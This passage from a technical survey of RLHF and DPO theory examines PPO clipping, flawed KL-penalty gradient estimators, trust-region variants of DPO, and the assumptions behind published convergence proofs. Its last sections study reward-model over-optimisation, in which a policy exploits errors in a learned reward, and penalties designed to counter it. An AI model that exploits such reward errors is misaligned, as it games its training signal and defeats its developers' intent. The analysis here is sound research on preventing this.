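where the clip function replaces any w outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising w above 1.2 no longer improves this term, so its gradient is zero. As Schulman and colleagues put it, clipping "removes the incentive" for moving w outside the interval. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping scored 0.82 at its best setting. The best adaptive KL penalty scored 0.74, the best fixed penalty 0.72, and no restriction at all −0.39.

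A zero gradient doesn't pull w back, and the gradients from other samples can push it further out. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) prove in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that this happens whenever the full gradient points in a direction that increases the violation. On standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks, this condition held for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. Some ratios exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks, although the upper clipping limit was 1.2.

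The KL can be large even if w stays in range, because w involves only the sampled token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and PPO samples the first. If the probabilities become 0.4, 0 and 0.6, w is 1 but KL(π_old‖π) is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove this in general for three or more actions.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the clipping rule as a limit on a noisy, single-sample estimate of total variation. The rule can treat rare tokens more strictly than common ones. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, w is 3, far outside the range, although the probability changes by only 0.002. If another token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75, w is 0.83, within the range, but the total variation is at least 0.15.

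*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample reproduces PPO's clipped gradient exactly. The coefficient is a step function that switches on at the edge of the clipping range. Once on, it cancels the gradient of the estimated improvement but doesn't reverse it, so the equivalence doesn't make clipping a KL limit. Wang and colleagues add a reversed gradient outside the range and use the KL to decide when to apply it. *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a projection that enforces a KL limit at each token.

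### Which penalty does the code apply?

The implicit radius relies on training following the gradient of the intended penalty. Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty in the reward, subtracting β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the score of each sampled response. Many later implementations instead add an estimate of the KL to the loss and compute its gradient by automatic differentiation. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this usually gives the wrong gradient.

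The KL is an average over responses drawn from π_θ, so changing θ changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. Differentiating an estimate on responses already sampled captures only the change in the log-ratios. Let u = π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x) for a response y drawn from π_θ.

| Estimate in the loss | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −log u | Reverse KL | Zero |
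| −log u + u − 1 | Reverse KL | Gradient of the forward KL |
| ½(log u)² | Close to the reverse KL if the policies are close | Gradient of the reverse KL |

The gradient in the first row is zero because probabilities must sum to one, so the gradient of log π_θ always averages to zero under π_θ. The penalty therefore adds noise to the training gradient but contributes nothing on average. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) confirms that the same estimate gives an unbiased gradient when placed in the reward. In the second row, the term u − 1 averages zero and is included only to reduce variance, but it supplies the whole gradient. The third estimate has the correct gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the KL.

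The estimate in the second row leads to a different optimum. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, the better response ends with probability 95.2%, as with the forward KL in the previous section, instead of 99.995%. In expectation, this penalty also has the forward KL's barrier against vanishing probabilities. But training samples responses from π_θ, so it will rarely draw the ones that produce this barrier. At θ = 20, the probability of sampling the worse response is about two in a billion. Almost all the restoring gradient comes from those samples, each with u around 240 million.

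Summing a separate KL loss for each token causes a further error, even if each token's gradient is correct. An early token affects which tokens the model produces later, and therefore how much KL those tokens add. The token-level loss omits this effect, so Tang and Munos call its gradient partial. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased estimator of the full gradient, using Rao-Blackwellisation to reduce its variance.

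How much these errors matter depends on the distance from π_ref. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that the second estimate and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They suggest that the two directions of KL nearly agree when the policies are close. The first estimate did worst, whatever the value of β. They also trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting far from it. The second estimate barely reduced the KL, whereas the correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster.

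### Moving the centre in DPO

Nothing in DPO limits the size of a policy update. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one form of the update, applied at regular intervals:

π_ref ← α · π_θ + (1 − α) · π_ref, with α between 0 and 1.

Despite its name ("TR" stands for trust region), the method does not limit how far the policy moves between updates of the reference. It can also take the policy much further from its starting point than it would go with a fixed reference. In the earlier run on one DPO pair with β = 0.1, the margin reached 60 after 100 steps and 83 after 1,000. If we replace the reference with the current policy every 100 steps, each block adds another 60, so the margin from the original reference grows linearly instead of logarithmically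 and reaches 600 after 1,000 steps.

Moving the reference can remove a finite solution. With 10% disagreement, ordinary DPO stops at a margin of 22. In TR-DPO, if the policy and its reference settled at the same point, every margin would be zero. For a log-linear policy, the gradient there is −β/2 times the average feature difference, which is zero only if the comparisons cancel exactly. Otherwise, training with a constant step size cannot settle. Finite runs can still benefit, and the TR-DPO paper reports better scores than standard methods, though at a higher KL from the original model.

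In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead try to limit each update. Their method, P²O, regularly saves the current policy as π_old and takes K gradient steps on the same batch. It multiplies each response's implicit reward, h = β log(π_θ/π_ref), by the ratio π_θ/π_old, clipped as in PPO, and adds a KL penalty towards π_ref.

They prove that KL(π_θ‖π_old) is at most about ε² if the ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, but they assume, rather than prove, that the ratio stays in this range. They also impose this condition only on responses in the dataset, while the KL covers every response. The policy could therefore move far on responses outside the dataset, as in the three-token example.

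Clipping is also weaker here than in PPO. PPO holds the advantage fixed, so a clipped term has no gradient. In P²O, h depends on θ, so under the paper's formula a clipped term still contributes the gradient of h, multiplied by 1 + ε or 1 − ε. The paper's claim that over-optimised pairs contribute no gradient therefore seems wrong, unless the code holds h fixed.

The convergence theorem doesn't assume a compact parameter set. It assumes that the loss is L-smooth, that gradients never exceed G and that the step size η is at most 1/L. After T batches, it bounds the average squared gradient by

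2(L(θ_0) − L*)/(ηTK) + Kε²G²,

where L(θ_0) is the starting loss and L* its lower bound. The second term doesn't shrink with T. With the recommended K = 3 and ε = 0.15, it is 0.0675G², so even an endless run has a guaranteed root-mean-square gradient of only 0.26G. This is weaker than claim 1, which requires the gradient to tend to zero.

The smoothness assumption is also doubtful, because clipping and taking a minimum make the gradient jump at the edges of the clipping range. Each new π_old changes the loss, so the decreases on successive batches don't simply add up as they do in the descent lemma.

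In the experiments, a small GPT-2 model trained with P²O ended with an average KL per token of 0.87, compared with 1.13 for DPO. With K = 5 instead of 3, the KL rose above 60 despite the clipping. Liu and colleagues suggest that ratios drift out of range after too many steps, a case their KL bound excludes. The experiments used models of at most about a billion parameters, with 400 training pairs and 100 evaluation pairs from each dataset. An accuracy near 55% therefore has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so many of the reported differences in accuracy could be noise.

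## What do published analyses of RLHF and DPO assume?

Nika and colleagues prove convergence rates for fitting a linear reward model, optimising a log-linear policy under the KL penalty, and log-linear DPO. For the reward model and DPO, they project the parameters onto a ball, and the constants in the rates are exponential in its radius. Much of that growth is an artefact of the proofs.

### Reward learning in a ball

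The reward is ⟨ω, φ(x, y)⟩, where the features φ have norm at most 1. After each gradient step on the logistic loss, the algorithm projects ω onto the ball of radius F. According to the theorem, the squared distance to the best ω in the ball falls like (1 − 1/n)^t after t steps, where n is the number of comparisons. This distance excludes directions in which moving ω leaves every reward gap in the data unchanged.

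The appendix gives the constants omitted from this rate. The smoothness constant is 2e^(2F), and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz constant shrinks like e^(−6F)/n. Their ratio determines the rate. If the shortest feature difference has norm 1 and F is large, the 1/n in the theorem stands for about e^(−8F)/(2n).

Most of this factor is avoidable. The proof bounds a sigmoid by e^(2F), although a sigmoid never exceeds 1. Using 1 as the bound shows that the loss is 1-smooth for every ω, inside or outside the ball. Only the curvature depends on F, because reward gaps in the ball can reach 2F, where σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is about e^(−2F).

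The table compares the number of steps needed to guarantee a tenfold reduction in squared error with 1,000 comparisons. The last column uses the tighter constants and assumes that the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the average of v_i v_iᵀ is 0.001, where v_i is now a difference of reward features.

| Radius F | Constants in the appendix | Tighter constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | 22,000 |
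| 3 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 930,000 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 51 million |

The proof also has a gap, because it bounds the squared gradient from below by adding up the squared gradients of the individual comparisons, ignoring that the individual gradients can cancel. If two people label the same pair in opposite ways, the gradient at ω = 0 is zero, but the lemma's lower bound is positive. The lemma would rule out any minimum inside the ball.

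If training starts at ω = 0, the strong-convexity argument from the section on compactness still gives a geometric rate, but the rate depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, not on n. For example, with four comparisons whose feature differences are (1, 0.01), (−1, 0.01), (1, −0.01) and (−1, −0.01), the minimum is at the origin, and near it a gradient step of size 1 shrinks the second coordinate by only 0.0025%. A tenfold reduction in that coordinate takes about 92,000 steps, although n is 4.

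This theorem needs projection only for data on which the loss has no finite minimiser. When a finite minimiser exists, gradient descent without projection also converges geometrically, as the section on compactness showed.

### Bounding reward gaps instead of parameters

The ball also has a statistical use. Nika and colleagues take their error bound for the learned reward from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Apart from a factor for how well the data cover the features and a small regularisation term, the error is of order

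(1/S) · √(d/n), with S = 1/(2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F)),

where d is the number of reward parameters. S is the same curvature factor, σ(2F)(1 − σ(2F)). Going from F = 1 to F = 5 multiplies 1/S by about 2,300, so the same guarantee needs about 5 million times as many comparisons.

The paper's definition of the reward class requires every reward to lie between 0 and 1, so no reward gap in the class exceeds 1, and the curvature factor is at least 0.197 for any F. The algorithm doesn't enforce this requirement, because it projects only onto the ball. If it projected onto the set where |⟨ω, v_i⟩| ≤ 1 for every comparison, the bound in the table would be about 12,000 steps at every radius.

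This set depends on the data and need not be compact. It is unbounded in any direction orthogonal to all the v_i, but the loss is constant in those directions. Both the optimisation and the statistical argument require a bound on reward gaps, and bounding the parameters is a restrictive way to get one.

### The policy stage without projection

For the second problem, Nika and colleagues require only that the starting parameters have norm at most B, because their bounds don't depend on the norm of later iterates.

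Let Ψ be the matrix whose columns are the features of every possible response to every training prompt. The update multiplies the gradient of J by the pseudo-inverse of ΨΨᵀ, and the theorem assumes that the columns of Ψ are linearly independent. The policy can then set the logit of each response freely. If e_t is the vector of differences between the current logits and those of π*, centred for each prompt, then

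e_(t+1) = (I − (ηβ/n)H_t) e_t,

where H_t contains a block diag(π) − ππᵀ for each prompt, with π the list of current response probabilities. The eigenvalues of H_t lie between 0 and 1, so for η ≤ n/β the distance to the optimal logits never increases. Bounded logits keep every probability above some constant C > 0, and C then gives a geometric rate.

The policy stage needs no projection of its own because each update moves the logits towards a finite optimum, which a logistic loss on separable data doesn't have. (Li and colleagues' proof for log-linear policies uses the same kind of contraction.) But the policy stage still depends on the projection of the reward model, because the proof assumes that the learned rewards are bounded.

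The rate in the main text is O(e^(−(t−1))/β). In the appendix the exponent is C(t − 1), where Y is the number of possible responses and

C = (1/Y) · exp(−1/β − 4(B + 1/β)√Y).

With two responses, β = 0.1 and B = 1, C is about 2 × 10^(−32), so a tenfold improvement in the bound takes about 10^32 steps. The update is much faster in the two-response example with rewards 1 and 0. Near the optimum, each step removes a fraction 2p(1 − p), or 0.009%, of the error, so a tenfold reduction takes about 25,000 steps.

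The paper likens the update to a natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient by how fast the policy's probabilities change with the parameters. A true natural gradient would include the current probabilities in the rescaling. Multiplying by the pseudo-inverse of H_t cancels H_t from the update and, with the step size rescaled to match, leaves e_(t+1) = (1 − ηβ)e_t, so the error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on C.

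The independence assumption can hold only if the model has at least as many parameters as there are possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 responses of 50 tokens. Nika and colleagues nevertheless call the assumption unrestrictive, because one can always construct other features.

### DPO in a ball that has to grow

For DPO, the algorithm projects onto the ball of radius B. The proof of the (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t rate repeats the lemma that does not account for cancelling gradients. The β in β/n is also doubtful. For log-linear DPO, the curvature and the smoothness constant are both proportional to β², so their ratio depends on β only through the product βB in the curvature factor.

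Projection has the same role here as in reward learning, but the radius B has to depend on β. The analysis assumes that the ball contains the parameters of both the reference policy and the optimal policy π*. These are at most 2B apart, so the log-odds of two responses can differ by at most 4B between the two policies. The actual difference is the reward gap between the responses divided by β, so a reward gap of 1 requires B to be at least 1/(4β).

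Nika and colleagues recommend β of order √(d/n) to get the best statistical rate, where d is now the number of policy parameters and n is the number of comparisons. With d = 100, this is 0.1 for 10,000 comparisons, which requires B to be at least 2.5, and 0.01 for a million, which requires at least 25. If B were fixed, the ball would exclude the policy that DPO is supposed to find once n was large enough. Letting B grow like 1/β does little harm to the optimisation bound, because βB stays constant.

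The bound B weakens the paper's result more when rewards are not linear in the features. In that case, RLHF has a permanent error, while DPO's extra error is of order β · KL(π_θ*‖π*), where π_θ* is the best log-linear fit. The paper concludes that lowering β makes this error vanish as data accumulate, provided the KL stays bounded. But the proof's constant contains Y · e^(2B), and at β = 0.01 and B = 25, β · e^(2B) is about 5 × 10^19. Keeping B fixed doesn't help, because β · KL(π_θ*‖π*) is exactly the gap between π_θ*'s J and the best J. As β falls, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward responses, which no policy in a fixed ball can do.

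According to a footnote in the same paper, the DPO loss is not smooth for tabular policies. This is true if the parameters are the probabilities. With two responses and a uniform reference policy, the loss is log(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^β), where p is the probability of the preferred response, and its slope goes to minus infinity as p goes to 0. The interval [0, 1] is compact, but the loss is infinite at p = 0, so compactness does not bound the gradient. With one softmax parameter per response, the policy is log-linear and the loss is smooth everywhere.

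### A bounded domain that gradient descent leaves

Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), the DPO variant with an added margin. Its loss is −log σ(βm − g), where m is the usual DPO margin and

g = γ · (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))

is fixed before training. The coefficient γ > 0 sets how strongly the method favours the preferred response. Their convergence claim, as the section on compactness described, assumes both smoothness and a bounded parameter domain.

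The second assumption is unnecessary if the claim is only that the gradient tends to zero, which follows from the descent lemma. Smoothness also holds on the whole parameter space for a log-linear policy, because the constant g shifts the logistic curve without making it steeper.

Their algorithm does not enforce the bound either, because it takes gradient steps with no projection. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over two responses, β = γ = 1, and the only comparison favours the first response, so g = 4. With step size 1, θ passes 5 after eight steps, compared with about 150 for plain DPO, and θ keeps growing after that. The gradient tends to zero, but the parameters do not converge to a stationary point, because none exists.

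Yang and colleagues also use a bounded domain to infer from a small gap in training loss, ε, that the policy's log-odds are close to those of the best policy in the class. Their bound on the root-mean-square difference in log-odds is of order √(ε/κ), where κ is the smallest value of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) over the comparisons at the best policy. They note that bounded parameters make κ positive.

But the best policy here is the one that fits the population's preferences. If it fits them exactly, κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who prefer one response in a pair to the other. κ is then at least 0.09 if every p lies between 10% and 90%. A condition on how much people disagree can therefore replace the condition on θ.

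### A constrained objective with no maximum

CPO comes from a modified RLHF objective that needs compactness to have a maximum. The modified objective is J plus γ times the average of log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) over the data. As the probability of a rejected response goes to zero, the added term goes to infinity while the reward and the reverse KL stay bounded, so without compactness the objective has no maximum for any γ > 0.

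In the two-response example with β = 0.1 and rewards 1 and 0, the added term is γθ, and the gradient becomes

p(1 − p)(1 − 0.1θ) + γ.

For γ above about 1.7 × 10^(−6), this is positive at every θ, so gradient ascent never stops.

Yang and colleagues describe the objective as strictly concave with a unique optimum, but its term −log π(y_l|x) is convex. They look for the optimum among policies that keep every probability above a positive constant, which form a compact set. They show that this set contains a stationary policy when γ is small enough, but J + γθ takes higher values further out than it does at that policy.

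In this example, "small enough" means γ below about 2 × 10^(−11). The margin g is then under 10^(−10), and CPO is practically the same as DPO. The CPO loss, which uses the reference policy's fixed probabilities, is well defined for any γ, but its interpretation as constrained RLHF needs the compact set.

### Bounds on multipliers

Yang and colleagues also consider the hard constraint that log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) is at least some γ > 0 for every comparison. The usual way to enforce a constraint is a primal-dual method, which adds a multiplier ν to the objective and updates it along with the policy. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls otherwise. A convergence proof then has to bound ν as well as θ.

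The constraint is easier to handle in the equivalent linear form π(y_w|x) − e^γ · π(y_l|x) ≥ 0, because the penalised objective J(π) + ν · (π(y_w|x) − e^γ · π(y_l|x)) is then concave and has a maximum for every ν. With the logarithmic form, the objective would be unbounded again.

A short argument bounds the optimal multiplier ν*. Let π_c be the best policy that satisfies the constraint, and let π_s be any policy that satisfies it with slack s > 0. At ν = ν*, π_c maximises the penalised objective, with value J(π_c). The value at π_s is at least J(π_s) + ν*s, so

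ν* ≤ (J(π_c) − J(π_s))/s.

Suppose the reference policy's log-odds for the preferred response are −20, the reward gap is 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 1. The optimal multiplier ν* is then 0.296. A policy that gives the preferred response 90% probability and the other response 10% has slack 0.63, so the argument implies that ν* is below 0.31. An algorithm can therefore keep ν between 0 and 0.31 without excluding the solution.

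This fails when labels conflict. If two people disagree about a pair, the constraints require each response to be more probable than the other, and no policy satisfies both with slack. The bound on the multipliers then no longer holds, although the same disagreement gives DPO a finite minimiser. Yang and colleagues avoid multiplier updates by deriving a closed form for the updates' effect, and then train with a logistic loss that has a different fixed margin for each comparison.

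### Smoothness on the whole space

*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* doesn't restrict the parameters. It studies DPO when the comparisons stay on the devices of N users, or clients. In each round, every client takes E gradient steps on its own data, and a server averages the results. The paper assumes L-smoothness for all θ, gradient noise with variance at most s², and a mean squared difference of at most κ² between the clients' gradients and the overall one (κ is unrelated to the curvature factor above). If every client takes part in all R rounds, the average squared gradient is at most

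2(L(θ_0) − L*)/(ηER) + 2Lηs²/N + 8L²η²Eκ²,

where L(θ_0) is the starting loss, L* is its infimum and η is at most 1/(8LE). If η is proportional to 1/√R, the whole bound falls like 1/√R. This is claim 1 (a vanishing gradient).

For single-step responses with features of norm at most 1, all three assumptions follow from the gradient and smoothness bounds for log-linear DPO. With β = 0.1, ten clients and five local steps, the paper's formulas give L = 0.21 and s² = 0.04, and κ² is at most 0.04. After 1,000 rounds at the largest permitted step size, the average squared gradient is at most 0.0035, while a single squared gradient can be as large as 0.04.

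When responses have several steps and the policy is log-linear at each one, the DPO loss is generally non-convex, because two responses soon pass through different states and their normalising sums no longer cancel. The loss is still smooth on the whole space, but for a fixed pair of H-step responses, the worst-case smoothness constant is 4β²H² + βH. The paper's constant grows only in proportion to H because it averages over responses drawn from the current policy, and offline data are not drawn from it. At β = 0.1 and H = 100, the worst-case constant is 410 and the paper's is 21 (for uncorrelated steps), so a step size based on the paper's constant may be about 20 times too large for offline data.

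The paper also covers clients that start from an outdated model, assuming that the model moves by at most a constant times k in k rounds. This assumption is unnecessary if gradients have norm at most G, because the model then moves by at most ηEGk.

### Fresh comparisons and the choice of sampler

Online DPO collects new comparisons during training instead of reusing a fixed dataset. If the true reward gap is finite, each response sometimes wins, so the average loss has a finite minimiser. In the two-response example with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the minimiser is θ = 10. The parameters can converge without a compact set, but the speed depends on how pairs are sampled during training.

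A pair of identical responses carries no information, so the speed of convergence depends on q, the probability that two sampled responses differ. With exact averages over people's choices and step size 4/β², each step near the solution reduces the error by a fraction 0.79q. If the sampler draws both responses uniformly, q = 1/2, and reducing the error tenfold takes about five steps. If it draws them from the current policy, q is about 0.00009 near the solution, and the same reduction takes about 32,000 steps.

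Both rates are linear. Weighting each uniformly sampled pair by 1/(σ(z)(1 − σ(z))), where z is β times the policy's current margin on that pair, can make the rate quadratic. In the example, this weighting with a suitable step size is Newton's method. If θ starts at 0, the error is 0.76 after one step, 0.013 after two and 0.000004 after three. With more than two responses, the weighting makes the curvature near the solution equal in every direction that changes the policy, so one step size still suits all of them.

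### Which restrictions are necessary?

The table marks each restriction as needed, replaceable or redundant for the result beside it. "Separable" here includes any dataset without a finite minimiser. The table also covers Yang, Xu and Lai's stability theorem from the section on compactness.

| Analysis and problem | Restriction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nika and colleagues: linear reward model | Projection onto a ball | Parameters converge geometrically | Needed if separable; otherwise replaceable by the finite minimiser |
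| Nika and colleagues: error of the learned reward | The same ball | Error of order √(d/n) | Replaceable by bounded reward gaps |
| Nika and colleagues: policy stage, free logits | Bounded start only | J converges geometrically | No projection needed if rewards are bounded |
| Li and colleagues: policy stage, log-linear | Bounded start and optimum | J converges at order T^(−1/4), plus a statistical error | No projection needed if the reward uses the same features |
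| Nika and colleagues: log-linear DPO | Projection onto a ball | Parameters converge geometrically | Needed if separable; otherwise replaceable by the finite minimiser |
| Yang, Xu and Lai: log-linear DPO, clean and flipped labels | Both runs assumed to stay in a ball | Distance between runs bounded for all time | Needed if separable; otherwise replaceable by finite minimisers for both runs |
| Yang and colleagues: CPO loss | Bounded domain, not enforced | Gradient tends to zero | Redundant, given smoothness |
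| Yang and colleagues: from loss to log-odds | Bounded parameters | Error of order √(ε/κ) | Replaceable by disagreement on every pair |
| Yang and colleagues: modified RLHF objective | Probabilities bounded away from zero | An optimal policy exists | Needed |
| Primal-dual method for a hard constraint | Bounded multipliers | Search region contains the optimal multiplier | Replaceable by a policy with slack |
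| *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*: DPO, log-linear at each step | None | Average squared gradient falls like 1/√R | None to replace |
| Online DPO, two responses, exact averages | None | Parameters converge at a linear or quadratic rate | None to replace |

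## Does staying near the reference policy guarantee a good policy?

Suppose the policy stage of RLHF converges exactly to π*. This policy is optimal for the reward used in training, normally a reward model r̂ fitted to comparisons, but its average true reward can still be low. Let e = r̂ − r* be the reward model's error, where r* is the true reward. The gain in average true reward over the reference policy π_ref equals the gain in average learned reward minus the rise in average error. The average learned reward of π* is at least as high as that of π_ref, but the average error can rise by more than the average learned reward.

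### Over-optimisation

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives an ordinary response 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% and a flawed one 0.1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the flawed response a reward of 2. The table shows the exact optimum of J for three values of β.

| β | KL from the reference | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
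|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

The policy in every row maximises the objective exactly. At β = 0.1, it gives the flawed response 99.6% of the time. A policy that always gave that response would have a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is well within the budgets implied by common values of β.

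Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with models from the GPT-3 family. They needed too many measurements to afford human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against the smaller models using PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

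With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), the gold reward relative to its starting value closely followed

d(a − b log d) for PPO, and d(a − b d) for best-of-n,

where a and b are fitted constants. Both curves rise and then fall. The PPO curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting value when the KL is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the factor is 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves peaked later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

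"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" sets the KL penalty to zero in most of its PPO runs. In the runs that varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The penalty raised the learned reward attainable at a given KL without measurably raising the gold reward, though the paper warns that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. In that experiment, then, a KL limit determined how far training went along the curve of gold reward against KL, but did not improve the curve.

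Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, and it models the KL budget and the amount of preference data as separate quantities.

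### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Random noise in the reward model doesn't necessarily make the true reward fall. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response rises linearly with its learned reward. Gao and colleagues therefore infer that the decline they observed needs another explanation.

One possibility is that the errors are occasionally enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a reward distribution heavy-tailed if

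e^(tx) · P(reward > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Heavy-tailed distributions include power laws but not normal or exponential distributions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average learned reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

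One such policy raises the total probability of responses with reward above a high threshold t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of the threshold. Those responses score more than t, so for large t the average reward rises by at least about c. The KL is at most (c/t) · log(1/P(reward > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL tends to zero as t grows.

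For example, let P(reward > x) = x^(−3) for x ≥ 1, and take c = 10. At t = 1,000, 1% of the policy's responses have a reward above the threshold, which raises the average reward by 15 at a KL of 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the average still rises by 15, but the KL is only 0.0003. If the reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a rise of 15 would require a KL of at least 112.5.

J then has no maximum at any β, and the normalising sum Z(x) in the closed form for π* is infinite. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL near zero also keeps the average true reward close to the reference policy's, so the learned reward can grow without limit while the true reward hardly changes. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the KL is more likely to grow than to vanish under a fixed penalty.

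Light tails help most when the error is also independent of the true reward. The factor exp(r̂/β) in the closed form is then the product of two independent factors, exp(r*/β) and exp(e/β). If both have finite averages, π* changes the distribution of true rewards as if the reward model had no error, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. If true rewards have no upper limit, lowering β therefore raises the average true reward without limit, as Kwa and colleagues also prove.

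This can fail if the error depends on the true reward, even when the errors are normal. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 if the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest learned rewards then go mostly to mediocre responses with large errors. As optimisation gets stronger, the average true reward tends to 1 instead of growing without limit (the paper gives the limit as 0).

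Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The models' scores on sampled text looked approximately normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. The researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences but found none that would make the construction work. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They suggest that dependence between error and true reward explains why Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw over-optimisation.

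A compact parameter set for the reward model rules out the heavy-tailed case when the reward is linear in bounded features, because all rewards then lie between −B and B. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy at KL divergence K from the reference can raise the average learned reward by at most B√(2K), which goes to zero as K does. A language model with a maximum response length also has finitely many possible rewards, so they can't strictly be heavy-tailed, though they may be large enough to behave that way in practice. But bounded rewards don't prevent over-optimisation at moderate KL, which occurs in the three-response example even though its rewards never exceed 2.

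### Penalising rare responses more strongly

The flawed response in that example has a reference probability of one in a thousand. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, few will include this response, so the reward model has little chance to learn its true reward. The KL penalty grows only logarithmically as the response becomes rarer under the reference policy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether over-optimisation happens because offline data lack the necessary information or because algorithms use the data badly. They find that a better algorithm can do much more with the same data. Their analysis relies on the coverage coefficient

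C(π) = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π.

It is 1 for the reference policy, 10 for a policy that always gives the good response in the example, and 1,000 for one that always gives the flawed response. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows why this quantity is useful:

average of |e| under π ≤ √(C(π) · average of e² under π_ref).

Comparisons reveal only reward differences, so e should be measured up to a constant for each prompt. The reward model's error on the flawed response is 3, which makes its mean squared error under the reference policy 0.009. For the policy that always gives this response, the bound is √(1,000 × 0.009) = 3, which equals the true error. Penalising C(π) therefore penalises the error a policy could be exploiting. This is a form of pessimism, which means giving a policy less credit when the data provide little information about it.

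The chi-squared divergence, in its usual form, is C(π) − 1. If we replace the KL penalty in the example with 0.1 times this divergence, the optimal policy gives the flawed response 1% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.53. At a weight of 0.01, these become 6% and 0.88. With the KL penalty, no value of β gives an average true reward above 0.49. But a chi-squared penalty can still be too weak, and at a weight of 0.001 the optimal policy gives the flawed response about half the time.

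Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties in a variant of DPO that they call χPO. Write w for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and halve the chi-squared term to simplify the formula. The optimal policy then satisfies

r = β(w + log w) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses, just as β log Z(x) did in the derivation of DPO. χPO can therefore train directly on comparisons after changing the function that turns probability ratios into rewards. The extra w increases the penalty on large ratios. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises any response's probability by a factor of at most 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

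The resulting guarantee needs coverage only of the policy one hopes to match, because the number of comparisons needed depends on that policy's C(π), which Huang and colleagues call single-policy concentrability. With enough data, χPO is therefore never much worse than the reference policy. The known guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class, much as the guarantee of Song and colleagues depends on global coverage. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a supervised term to the DPO loss doesn't give a single-policy guarantee unless the policy class is convex, a condition that language models don't meet.

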